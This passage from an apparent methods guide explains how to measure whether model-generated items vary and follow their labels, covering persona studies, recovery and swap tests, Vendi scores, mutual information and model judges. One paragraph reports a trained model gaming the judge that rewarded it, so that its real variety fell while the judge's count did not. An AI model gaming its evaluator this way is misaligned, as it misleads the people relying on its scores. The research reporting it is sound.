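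The human coverage is 1.00 by construction, because it compares the human sample with itself. A fresh sample of people would probably score somewhat lower. The real people were all from the United States, while the personas came from many countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. They tested mostly small and medium-sized open models and none of the general-purpose systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

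Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 also had an effect size above 6, which means that it pushed the high and low groups much too far apart. The paper compares these values with research on people, where an effect size of 2 already counts as "huge". That benchmark is a little too strict here, because it comes from comparisons such as men with women, whereas these groups differ by design in the trait being measured. If researchers ranked real people by their own scores and compared the top third with the bottom third, a bell-shaped distribution would give an effect size of about 4.1, so values from 7.7 to 13.7 are still far too high.

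These models follow part of the label. They respond strongly to the words "high extraversion", so the label predicts the score very well, but simulated people who share that level of the trait hardly differ. In the terms used for topics, between-label separation is high and within-label variety is low. These caricatures would do well on a test that checks only whether high scorers rank above low scorers.

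The self-introductions suggest that a model can mention a persona's attribute without acting on it. On average, 89% of them mentioned the persona's gender, 86% the country and 57% the politics, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. Yet in the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. The study had no human answers to the dilemmas, so it can't show how much politics should matter. Still, a researcher who read the introductions would expect a politically mixed population and find almost no sign of one in the moral answers.

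When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose slowly but stayed far below the human level, and the clumping got worse. Training models specifically to play personas reduced coverage in both cases they tested. It fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when Llama-3.1-8B became CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 to 0.56 when Qwen3-32B had similar training.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that longer descriptions brought simulated people closer together. They started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. At each stage, the models answered the same set of questions as each persona. The researchers averaged the internal numbers the model computed while answering and measured the distance between personas.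 In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 with two attributes to 5.90 with five. Adding education accounted for most of the drop, bringing the distance to 7.55.

Longer prompts don't seem to be the reason. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the same attributes in anything from 12 to about 2,050 tokens, the distances between the model's internal numbers did not decline steadily. They suggest that the attributes interfere with each other inside the model. These distances are only a proxy for differences in behaviour, but they also report some behavioural evidence. Personas with only an age and a gender correctly predicted whether marketing emails would get many clicks 70% of the time, against 58.57% for detailed customer profiles. The detailed profiles differed in content as well as length, so the comparison supports using simple personas for that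 task but doesn't prove that detail makes personas more alike.

Some studies find that personas change a model's answers by about as much as real people's answers differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one field of a simulated employee's profile at a time and had the model fill in the questionnaires again. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real employees in those roles. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 between real employees.

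But questionnaires may be an unusually easy case. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven models personas such as "left-wing" or "aged 20 to 39", and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with differences between real groups in a European survey. A score of 1 would mean the patterns matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was 0.60 on a 40-question survey of values, but -0.03 when the researchers measured how probable the models found various replies to everyday requests and personal dilemmas. The personas recognisably changed how the models described themselves, but not the kind of reply they would give. Questionnaires alone may therefore be poor evidence of how personas affect generated stories or conversations.

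### Guessing the label and swapping labels

In a *recovery test*, a judge sees an item without its label and guesses which label it was made for. The judge can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier. With four labels, random guessing is right 25% of the time. A higher score means the items carry some information about their labels, so the mutual information between the two is above zero. Cross-scoring, the method that Wang, Gui and colleagues used to detect stock reasoning in agents, is a recovery test that uses the model's own probabilities to guess the label.

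Psychologists have long done something similar with questionnaires. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), experts judged which trait each personality question was meant to measure, and embedding models assigned traits to the questions by comparing the texts. The study scored both against the traits the questions are known to measure.

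In a *swap test*, you exchange the labels of two finished items to see whether anyone notices. One version shows a judge both items and both labels and asks which label belongs to which item. A judge who guesses will be right half the time. In the earlier set of ten traits, few people would notice if the items for honesty and courage were swapped, since both are about an error in a boss's report. They would notice at once if the thrift item, about a loan, were swapped with the tact item, about a wedding speech.

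In the earlier example with four labels, 70% of the items were on the default topic and 30% were on their label's own topic. A judge who goes by topic alone would be sure of the answer for the 30% and would guess for the rest, with a one in four chance of being right. The recovery score would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. In the swap test, the judge can solve a pair if at least one of the two items is on its label's own topic, which happens 51% of the time. Guessing on the other pairs brings the score to 75.5%, which looks respectable even though 70% of the items are on the same topic.

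The swap test is more practical for long lists because judges only have to choose between two labels, rather than keep 236 countries in mind while reading a story. The result depends on which labels are paired, though. In a list of 3,000 values, most random pairs have little in common and will be easy to tell apart, so it makes sense to also include some pairs of closely related labels. If judges fail on those, it may be because the labels mean nearly the same thing.

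Another version of the test also checks the reviewers. The researcher secretly swaps some of the labels before sending the items for review. If reviewers rate the mislabelled items about as relevant as the correctly labelled ones, high ratings are not evidence that the items follow their labels. This is a real risk with broad traits, because almost any difficult situation at work can call for honesty, courage, patience or tact.

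### Masking the label and its cues

An item can pass both tests, as it can pass cross-scoring, just by naming its label. Nationality is especially easy to guess, because a single mention of a fjord or an olive tree is enough.

The remedy is to hide the label and its obvious cues before testing. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They had five models write children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities, with five stories per prompt and 120,625 per model. They distinguish *templated localization*, which puts local names, food and places into a generic story, from *holistic localization*, which also changes the plot, setting and values. In their example, a customer returns extra change in a story about honesty. A templated version for India replaces the sandwich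 with a samosa, while a holistic version might have a driver in Mumbai turn his auto-rickshaw around to return a passenger's bag.

As a recovery test, Bhatt and colleagues first trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the full story. For GPT-4o mini, the model that Rettberg and Wigers also studied, its accuracy score was 0.968 out of 1, against 0.005 for random guessing. They then ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each word was associated with a given nationality, and masked the top-ranked words in that nationality's stories. With the top 11% masked, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other four models, the figure was between 9% and 17%. Masking random words lowered the score more slowly.

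Masking could have made the stories impossible to classify simply by leaving nothing readable, so the researchers also measured how much wording the stories shared. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap in four-word sequences between stories for different nationalities rose by 28% after masking. It went from 74% to 83% of the overlap between stories for the same nationality. One sequence shared by stories for all 193 nationalities was "there lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name.

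This is strong evidence that the most recognisable national differences lie in a limited set of words, but weaker evidence that the plots are the same. Only about 2% of four-word sequences overlapped, even after masking, and two stories can share a plot without sharing any sentences. The prompt also fixed the topic, so we would expect some resemblance between two stories about honesty.

The classifier's fall to chance is also hard to interpret because Bhatt and colleagues trained it on complete stories but tested it on masked ones. It had learned to rely on names and places, and while those were available, training did little to make it learn subtler signs of nationality. A classifier trained on masked stories might do better. Even after masking, stories for the same nationality shared more wording than stories for different ones, so some information about the label remained.

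*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. The label is the gender of a story's main character, and a classifier tries to predict it from embeddings of the text. The researchers test the classifier first on full stories, where names and words such as "she" should make the task easy, and then on stories with the names and gender terms masked. A failure on the masked stories would be uninformative if the classifier also failed on the full ones. The researchers also keep all the stories by one model about one occupation together, in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising a combination of model and occupation it has already seen.

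Even with careful masking, a trained classifier can pick up signals unrelated to the label's meaning. If a model named the main character Maya in every item for honesty and Daniel in every item for courage, a classifier would learn to use the names. Removing them might leave other patterns, such as slightly longer items for one label. A classifier is therefore better at detecting any remaining trace of the label, but a person who hasn't studied the set is a better judge of whether an item suits its label, because they can't use these patterns.

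How much to mask depends on the purpose of the items. If someone wants the same maths problem with familiar names and currencies for each country, those details are all the label was meant to change. If a set of stories should represent different cultures, names and places should be hidden. Masking every word related to the label would be a mistake, because it could also remove the substance. An item about thrift would be hard to recognise without any mention of money, prices or saving. A sensible compromise is to reduce each item to a sentence about its central problem, without names, places or a stated moral, and have the judge guess the label from that.

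Recovery tests can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real connection. Song and colleagues asked seven models whether a given text measured a given trait or value. On established questionnaires, the average accuracy scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 out of 1. This is unsurprising, since the wording of a question about having a "forgiving nature" makes it fairly clear that the trait is agreeableness. The researchers then tested the models on replies to realistic requests and dilemmas. Earlier research had shown which replies went with which traits by having 681 people rate how similar each reply was to their own thinking. On these replies, the average score was only 0.09, close to chance.

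The people's ratings are evidence of a real link, but often a modest one. A reply qualified if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the trait, and at 0.30 the trait accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings. It isn't surprising that models couldn't guess such links from the text.

Song and colleagues also rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the recovery score fell from 0.85 to 0.68. The new wording describes talkativeness at least as vividly as the old, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an item has stopped measuring its trait. Giving an item to people and studying their answers is a better way to find out what it measures.

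### Test items and what they measure

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate 154 datasets for testing the behaviour of other models. Crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. These ratings are good evidence about individual questions, but they don't show whether the questions for one behaviour would have served equally well for another. More recent evaluations use whole situations instead of simple questions. Song and colleagues list one by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2026), which measures models' dispositions with generated situational judgment tests. These tests describe a situation and offer several ways to respond. Song and colleagues class the items as only partly validated.

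Psychologists have a stricter standard. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those from tests of different traits. Discriminant validity is the counterpart of target tracking for items that are meant to measure something. It depends on people's answers, so a new test of patience whose scores mostly followed people's courage would fail, even if every question mentioned patience.

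Campbell and Fiske's classic procedure measures several traits with at least two methods each and compares the correlations. A trait passes if the two methods agree on it better than chance, and if this agreement is stronger than any correlation between different traits, whether they are measured by different methods or the same one. The same-method comparison catches tests in which people get similar scores on everything because the questions all have the same format.

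*Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* has the data to try this on model-written items. GPT-4 wrote eight situations for each of five narrow traits, and 443 people answered them along with an established questionnaire. The two tests of the same trait correlated at 0.53 on average, ranging from 0.36 for compliance to 0.68 for self-consciousness.

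Like compliance, openness to ideas and self-discipline fail the Campbell–Fiske comparison. Scores on the questionnaire's scale for openness to ideas correlated at 0.48 with the model's items for that trait, but at 0.57 with its items for gregariousness. Scores on the self-discipline scale correlated at 0.44 with the model's items for self-discipline, but at 0.52 (ignoring the sign) with its items for self-consciousness. Only gregariousness and self-consciousness pass all three requirements.

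This doesn't mean that GPT-4 wrote the same items for different traits. The questionnaire's own scales were highly correlated with each other, so the traits probably overlap in the people tested. Short tests also give less reliable scores, which weakens their correlations with everything, including the trait they are meant to measure. But the result is less reassuring than the model-written test's lower average correlation between traits suggests.

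In the same paper, ChatGPT-5 also wrote 200 items, which seven doctoral students in psychology then rated. Among other things, they judged whether each item's situation was necessary for revealing the trait. The score runs from -1, if no rater thinks so, to 1, if all of them do. The average was 0.71, which is the score an item gets when six of the seven raters think so. Openness to ideas had the highest average, 0.84, and compliance again had the lowest, 0.60, although the differences between traits could have been due to chance. The raters knew which trait each item was for, so this wasn't a recovery test. They could approve a situation as essential for compliance without considering whether it would be just as useful for self-discipline.

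Other research has been more encouraging. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) found that model-generated survey items correlated with unrelated traits about as much as official items did, and concluded that models can write items without much unintended overlap. These items were short survey questions, which can describe a trait directly. An item that describes a situation has to reveal the trait through what people choose to do, and the same choice may have several motives.

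Discriminant validity can also be tested in simulated people. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) ran 360 Campbell–Fiske tests on six narrow traits. In 99% of them, different ways of measuring a trait agreed better than chance, but only 68% passed all three requirements. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often failed the requirements that compare different traits. The models therefore had more trouble keeping some trait labels apart than others, which the overall pass rate doesn't show.

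A very repetitive set of items can still have good discriminant validity. Eight situations for gregariousness could all be about whether to go to an office party and still measure gregariousness well. Even items for different traits can share a situation, because the answer options also determine what an item measures. One human-written item for self-consciousness describes a presentation in which two colleagues start laughing and whispering. Respondents can check their clothes, lose their train of thought, carry on, or ask whether something was unclear. With different options, such as reporting the colleagues or making a joke, the same presentation could test compliance or gregariousness.

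## Measuring how far items concentrate on a few topics

The easiest way to measure collapse across labels is to sort the items into topics in a spreadsheet with the labels hidden, count the topics, and then check which labels the items in each topic had.

1. Generate several items for each label, or at least for a sample of the labels. Number the items, store the labels in a separate file and put the items in random order.
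2. Reduce each item to one sentence about its central problem, without names, places or any mention of the label.
3. Sort the sentences into topics. A person or a model can write topic definitions from a first batch and apply them to the rest, or a clustering program can group sentences with similar embeddings. A second coder should sort a sample independently, because disagreements show which definitions are vague.
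4. Count the items in each topic and calculate how concentrated they are.
5. Match the labels to the items again and make a table with a row for each label and a column for each topic. A default topic fills its column nearly all the way down.
6. Calculate the mutual information between label and topic. Then shuffle the labels among the items and calculate it again, to see how much arises by chance.

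Hiding the labels from coders keeps the labels from influencing the coding. A coder who knows that a scenario about a faulty report was written for "courage" may record its topic as courage. If coders do this throughout, every label will seem to have its own topic.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) automated similar steps to measure the variety of factual claims in 1.7 million responses from 27 models. One model broke each response into claims, and another put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. This rule is stricter than a topic coder would want. "Maya corrects a report that her boss wrote" implies "Maya corrects a report", but not the reverse, so the two would be in different groups. Wright and colleagues checked samples with a model they had validated against human ratings. It scored the groups 4.17 out of 5 for quality, but classified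 about 14% of the claims it checked from outside a group as belonging in that group. These errors separate near-duplicates and make a set look more varied than it is.

### One hundred labels and forty-two topics

Suppose a model writes one item for each of 100 labels. Forty items are about topic A, 20 are about topic B, and the other 40 each have a topic of their own. Here are five ways to describe the set.

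| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct topics | 1 + 1 + 40 | 42 | How many topics turn up at all? |
| Largest share | 40 / 100 | 40% | How common is the main default topic? |
| Effective number (Shannon) | 2^3.65 | 12.6 | How many equally common topics would be as hard to predict? |
| Effective number (inverse Simpson) | 1 / 0.204 | 4.9 | How many equally common topics would repeat as often? |
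| Pairs that share a topic | 970 / 4,950 | 19.6% | How often do two random items repeat a topic? |

The 3.65 in the Shannon figure is the topics' entropy in bits. Inverse Simpson is 1 divided by the sum of the squared topic shares. That sum is 0.40² + 0.20² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.204, which is also the chance that two random draws land on the same topic if the first item is put back before the second draw. If it isn't put back, the chance is the share of pairs in the last row. Topic A supplies 780 matching pairs and topic B supplies 190.

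The results differ so much because the measures weight the 40 one-off topics differently. These topics make up 40 of the 42 distinct topics and contribute 73% of the entropy, but they contribute only 2% of the sum of squares and nothing to the largest share.

To check whether a question bank covers a syllabus, someone needs the number of distinct topics or, better, a list of them, but for drawing exams from the bank, it matters more how often two items share a topic. If an examiner picked five of these 100 items at random, at least two would be on the same topic 81% of the time, which is much more often than most people would expect from 42 topics. Wright and colleagues chose the Shannon version because it balances common and rare claims, and because doubling the score means the set is effectively twice as diverse.

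The Shannon version can rise with the length of the label list even when the default topics stay just as dominant, though, so comparing Shannon figures from lists of different lengths would be misleading. If the list grew to 1,000 labels and the pattern stayed the same, with 40% of items on topic A, 20% on topic B and the rest on topics of their own, the Shannon effective number would rise from 12.6 to about 31.5. The inverse Simpson figure would only move from 4.9 to 5.0, and the share of matching pairs from 19.6% to 20.0%.

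Wright and colleagues point out that taking the same number of samples from two models doesn't fully solve this problem. A small sample may include nearly everything a repetitive model writes but miss many of the rare topics of a more varied one, which makes the two look closer than they are. They therefore estimate *coverage*, the share of a model's output that belongs to topics already in the sample:

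V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of items, f₁ is the number of topics that occur once and f₂ is the number that occur twice. In the 100-label example, f₁ is 40 and f₂ is 0, so coverage is 60%. If the 100 labels were a random sample from a longer list, about 40% of further items would be on new topics. To compare models, Wright and colleagues use *rarefaction*, randomly discarding items until every sample's coverage matches the lowest.

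The coder's definitions can change the results even more than the sample size. Suppose topic A is "a mistake in a report", and a second coder divides it into four topics of 10 items each, depending on who finds the mistake. The Shannon figure rises from 12.6 to 21.9 and inverse Simpson from 4.9 to 11.9, although the items are the same. Two sets are comparable only if the same coder, or the same clustering program with the same settings, sorted both. Publishing the topic definitions with a few examples also helps readers decide whether they would have divided the items the same way.

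### The Vendi score

A count of topics treats any two topics as equally different. The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, works from the similarity of each pair of items instead and doesn't need topics at all. For n items, the similarities fill a table K with n rows and n columns, in which each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the whole table by n and calculating its eigenvalues, λ, gives n numbers that add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

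Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the table's content lies along one of several independent directions. If items on the same topic have a similarity of 1 and items on different topics have a similarity of 0, the non-zero eigenvalues are the topics' shares. In the 100-label example they are 0.40, 0.20 and forty values of 0.01, so the Vendi score is 12.6, the same as the Shannon effective number. Friedman and Dieng prove that the score for n items ranges from 1 when they are identical to n when they have nothing in common.

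Average dissimilarity is a poor substitute for the Vendi score because it can never exceed 1, so it hardly changes once a set is fairly varied. With two equally common, unrelated topics it is 0.50, with four it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. The Vendi scores for the same sets are 2, 4 and 8.

Real embeddings seldom give similarities near 0, which makes it harder to read the Vendi score as the effective number of different items. If items on different topics in the 100-label set had a similarity of 0.7, like the replies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the score would fall from 12.6 to 3.3. Even 100 items on 100 different topics would score only 7.2 at that similarity. So a Vendi score of 7 doesn't mean a set contains seven topics, but the score is useful for comparing sets of the same size with the same embedding model.

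Like the topic counts, the score can give more or less weight to common items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting for this, the order q. An order of 1 gives the original score. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they respond to rare items, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the infinite-order score for the 100-label set would be 2.5, which is 1 divided by the largest share.

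### Bringing the labels back

None of these figures shows whether the items follow their labels. *Conditional Vendi Score* therefore uses a second table, K_T, which contains the similarities between labels, alongside the table of similarities between items, K_X. Multiplying the entries in matching positions gives a third table, K_X∘K_T, where a pair has a high value only if both its items and its labels are similar. If H(K) stands for the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, the two new scores are:

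Conditional-Vendi = exp[H(K_X∘K_T) − H(K_T)]

Information-Vendi = exp[H(K_X) + H(K_T) − H(K_X∘K_T)]

The Vendi score is the product of Conditional-Vendi, which corresponds to within-label variety, and Information-Vendi, which corresponds to mutual information. In the earlier set, 70% of items are on a default topic and 30% are on their own label's topic. With similarities of 0 and 1, that set has a Conditional-Vendi of 1.84 and an Information-Vendi of 1.52, which multiply to a Vendi score of 2.79.

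One of the paper's experiments illustrates the split with images. An image generator drew up to 10 kinds of animal, from prompts that either named the animal or asked only for "an animal". The Vendi score rose with the number of kinds of animal in both cases. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly only when the prompts didn't name the animal, because when they did, the variety came from the prompts.

#### One item per label

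Like the estimate of mutual information from topic counts, this split fails when every label has only one item. With four unrelated labels, for example, K_T has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying K_X by K_T entry by entry removes every similarity between different items and leaves K_T. Conditional-Vendi is then exp(H(K_T) − H(K_T)) = 1, and Information-Vendi equals the whole Vendi score.

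If the four items are completely different, Information-Vendi is therefore 4, the highest possible value. It would be 4 whether the model followed every label perfectly or ignored the labels and happened to pick four different topics. For the same reason, the 100-label example would have an Information-Vendi of 12.6, even though 60 of its items are on two default topics. The data can't separate the effect of the label from chance, because they contain only one item per label.

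*Conditional Vendi Score* presents not needing repeated outputs for the same prompt as an advantage of its method. This works if many prompts resemble each other, because similar prompts stand in for repeats. The paper's test on stories used 20,000 stories for each temperature setting, covering 10 genres with 20 subjects and themes each. As the temperature rose from 0.4 to 1.3, Conditional-Vendi increased from 45.4 to 49.6. A list of 100 distinct traits has few similar prompts to stand in for repeats. The method also needs a lot of data. In tests on captioned images, the basic version of Conditional-Vendi had not stabilised at 25,000 samples, while a version that uses only the largest eigenvalues stabilised before 15,000.

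If the list of labels is long, generating ten items for every label may be too expensive. A reasonable compromise is to generate one item for every label to measure concentration, and ten items for each of 20 randomly chosen labels to test whether the labels have any effect.

#### Shuffling the labels

With only a few items per label, labels and topics will seem somewhat related by chance. Shuffling the labels among the items many times, while each item keeps its topic, and averaging the recalculated mutual information gives the chance level. With four labels and four equally common topics, this average is 1.14 bits for two items per label, 0.19 bits for ten and about 0.02 bits for 100. The chance level also rises with the number of labels and topics, so ten items per label may be plenty for four labels but too few for 100.

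Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, describe the same bias in the comparison of clusterings. If every point is a cluster by itself in both clusterings, the mutual information reaches its maximum, log N, for any N points. More generally it tends to rise as the clusters get smaller, so a coder could make a model look responsive to its labels just by splitting the topics finely enough. The standard correction is *adjusted mutual information*:

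AMI = (I − E) / (½[H(X) + H(T)] − E)

I is the observed mutual information, E is its average over all shuffles, and H(X) and H(T) are the entropies of the topics and labels. The score is 1 when topics and labels match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. With 100 items per label, the set with a 70% default topic scores about 0.34. The 100-label set with one item each scores exactly 0, because shuffling labels that occur only once doesn't change the mutual information, so E equals I. We therefore can't tell from this score whether the model followed its labels or ignored them.

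Klede and colleagues contribute a faster way to estimate E, by random sampling, for data with very many clusters. They also estimate how much the shuffled values vary, so the score can be given in standard deviations above chance. For a few hundred items, a thousand ordinary shuffles are enough. If only three of those shuffles match or exceed the observed value, chance is an unlikely explanation. Cross-scoring, which Wang and colleagues applied to agents, is an alternative that doesn't require topics.

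### Words, embeddings and model judges

Most published figures on variety come from automatic measures that skip topic coding. Word-based measures take the least computation. For example, *distinct-n* divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set by the total number of sequences, and *self-BLEU* measures how many short sequences the texts share. Both miss ideas that are repeated in different words. The earlier scenarios about Maya, Daniel and Priya share a faulty report but few whole phrases, so they would score as varied on both measures.

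Ratios like distinct-n also fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) therefore compared texts in pairs instead. It had 50 model samples for each comparison but only about three human responses, so the ratios would have differed greatly because of sample size alone.

Variety in words and variety in meaning may be only weakly related. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) measured both across five tasks, with one output per input, and found a correlation of −0.14 between them. In story writing, instruction-tuned models used a wider range of words than their base models but a narrower range of meanings, so measuring words alone would have suggested that tuning made the stories more varied.

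Embedding-based measures handle paraphrase better than word-based ones, though how much better depends on the text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 measures on pairs of small sets of sentences, checking how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which set was more diverse. On sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed 48% of the time, about chance, and a Vendi score based on embeddings agreed 81% of the time. But half of the comparison involved deliberately bad sentences, some with their words in random order, which word-based measures score as variety. On well-formed sentences the gap was much smaller, with self-BLEU at 74% and the Vendi score at 80%. The smaller gap is more relevant here because generated items are usually fluent.

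Embeddings work less well when every item shares some of the same material. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach. Much of each solution was *scaffolding*, text that appears whatever the approach, such as a restatement of the problem. For the typical problem, 61% of the words overlapped. Both word and embedding distances were much worse at detecting different approaches when there was more scaffolding. Simple rewording could also put two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches.

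Lee and colleagues then tested whether five measures could identify which of two sets contained more approaches. The measures did well when one set used a single approach and the other used two, but much worse when the sets used two and three, or three and four. Items made from one template have scaffolding too, such as a named character, a workplace and a decision to make, which is the main reason to reduce each item to one sentence before computing embeddings. The results also suggest that embeddings will detect a severe collapse but may miss a moderate improvement after a prompt change.

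Even with good embeddings, researchers have to choose a formula that turns them into one number. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 of them on sets of 10,000 simulated points and 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They changed one property of the sets at a time:

- *variety*, the number of topics
- *balance*, how evenly the items are spread over the topics
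- *disparity*, how different the topics are from each other

In the 100-label example, variety is 42, and balance is low because topics A and B dominate. Disparity depends on whether the 40 one-off topics range from rescues to wedding speeches or are all office disputes. Topic counts can't show this difference.

No formula responded to only one of the three properties. The most popular one, the average distance over all pairs, did worse than several alternatives, and its average correlation with the true order of the sets was only about half as high on real text as on simulated data. The best overall was *graph entropy*, which first links the embeddings into a network. Its average correlation on real text was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using average distance at all, which may be too strong, since its performance varied a lot with the embedding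 model and they tested single sentences rather than stories or scenarios. But someone looking for collapse across labels has good reason to prefer a measure that responds to balance.

A model can also judge whether two items are about the same thing. Lee and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with their human reference labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people about stories 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. People agreed less with each other about genre, tone and style than about quality, so the judge accounts for only part of the disagreement on variety.

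A model judge that usually agrees with people can still badly misestimate how many pairs share a topic. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), a model judge assessed 50 pairs of solutions that people considered the same and 50 they considered different. It labelled 37 of the first 50 and 9 of the other 50 as the same, for an accuracy of 78%. Suppose a judge with these error rates compared every pair in the 100-label set. It would correctly match 74% of the 970 pairs that share a topic and wrongly match 18% of the 3,980 that don't. It would therefore label 29% of all pairs as sharing a topic, when the true figure is 19.6%. The estimate is too high because about four times as many pairs differ in topic as share one, so the judge wrongly matches more pairs than it misses.

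Anyone who has measured a judge's error rates on a hand-coded sample can correct for them. Here, subtracting 0.18 from the reported share and dividing by 0.56 (0.74 − 0.18) recovers 19.6%, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on the full set as on the sample.

Judges have biases. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second one 87% of the time, even though they had randomised the order. They then had it score each set from 1 to 5 instead, and averaged five attempts. A judge also becomes unreliable once someone optimises for its scores. Lee and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for solutions that one judge counted as different. The number of approaches fell by 18% during training according to that judge, but by 38% according to a second judge that was not used in training. The same could happen on a smaller scale when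 someone keeps rewriting a prompt until the output scores well with a judge, so it makes sense to save a different judge, or a person, for the final check.

The three kinds of measure agree only moderately about diversity. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared them on sets of ten creative responses, averaged over 60 experimental conditions. The rank correlation was 0.67 between the model judge and embeddings, 0.67 between embeddings and word sequences, and 0.55 between the judge and word sequences. The word-sequence measures were near their maximum once the judge gave a set 2 or 3 out of 5, so they couldn't distinguish moderately varied sets from very varied ones. A sensible routine is to use embeddings to find likely near-duplicates in a large set, a judge to sort them, and a person to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

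### A test with 620,000 Wikipedia topics

In 2024, Chen, Waheed and colleagues tried to measure the variety of text collections far too large for a model to read at once (*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*). A model first looks at small random samples and proposes criteria for grouping the texts, such as subject or style. It then sorts ten random texts at a time into clusters and checks its own reasoning. The researchers repeated this 5,000 times. The *LLM cluster score* is the average of C/S, where C is the number of clusters in a batch and S is the number of texts per cluster.

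A batch of ten items from the 100-label set might contain four on topic A, two on topic B and four that each have a different topic. That makes six clusters with an average of 1.67 items, so the score is 3.6. The highest possible score is 10, for ten texts that all differ. Small batches limit what the score can detect, because items that repeat a topic seldom appear in the same batch when repeats are rare. Even if every item were sorted correctly, a collection with 100 equally common topics would score about 9.2, and one with 1,000 topics about 9.9.

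To produce collections with different amounts of variety, the researchers had GPT-4 extract 620,000 topic labels from Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o then wrote textbook-style passages for 100,000 or 300,000 of these topics, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic. The cluster score was generally higher for 300,000 topics, and it rose and then fell as the number of passages per topic increased. Older measures, including word-sequence ratios and compressed file size, barely distinguished the collections or gave conflicting results. Conventional clustering of embeddings gave lower diversity scores to the collections with 300,000 topics than to those with 100,000.

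The researchers then trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text mixed with the synthetic passages. Across eight reasoning and general-knowledge benchmarks, models generally did better when the synthetic text had a higher cluster score. The larger model gained more from extra diversity. The smaller model stopped gaining from it at some point in pretraining, but still benefited after instruction fine-tuning.

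Prompts that varied the style and the intended reader produced higher scores and better models than prompts that varied only the topic. But when the prompt offered several topics and let GPT-4o choose a combination, diversity fell, possibly because the model kept choosing similar combinations. Too much synthetic text was harmful even when it was varied. In one series, accuracy improved as the synthetic portion grew from 1 to 20 billion tokens, then dropped sharply at 34 billion and above.

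These results are decent evidence that variety in training data is useful, but they don't isolate its effect. The collections also ranged from 0.58 billion to 4.43 billion tokens, and the researchers weighted each to count as 4.5 billion during training. The models trained on the smallest collection nearly eight times and the largest about once, so some of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from less repetition. Repetition can't explain everything, since adding more passages per topic eventually stopped helping. The cluster score also doesn't account for which topic each passage was written for, so it measures how concentrated the passages are but not how well they track their assigned topics.

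*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on synthetic data from one or several sources. It found that the diversity of the sources and the size of the models that wrote the data jointly affected how well the fine-tuned models resisted attempts to get around their safety training. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on several synthetic sets of school maths problems, and found that accuracy correlated with the diversity of the set. It measured diversity against a reference set made by generating one new problem from each problem in an existing collection. The same kind of reference set could work for a list of labels, if someone can supply one good item for each label.

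## How much similarity counts as collapse

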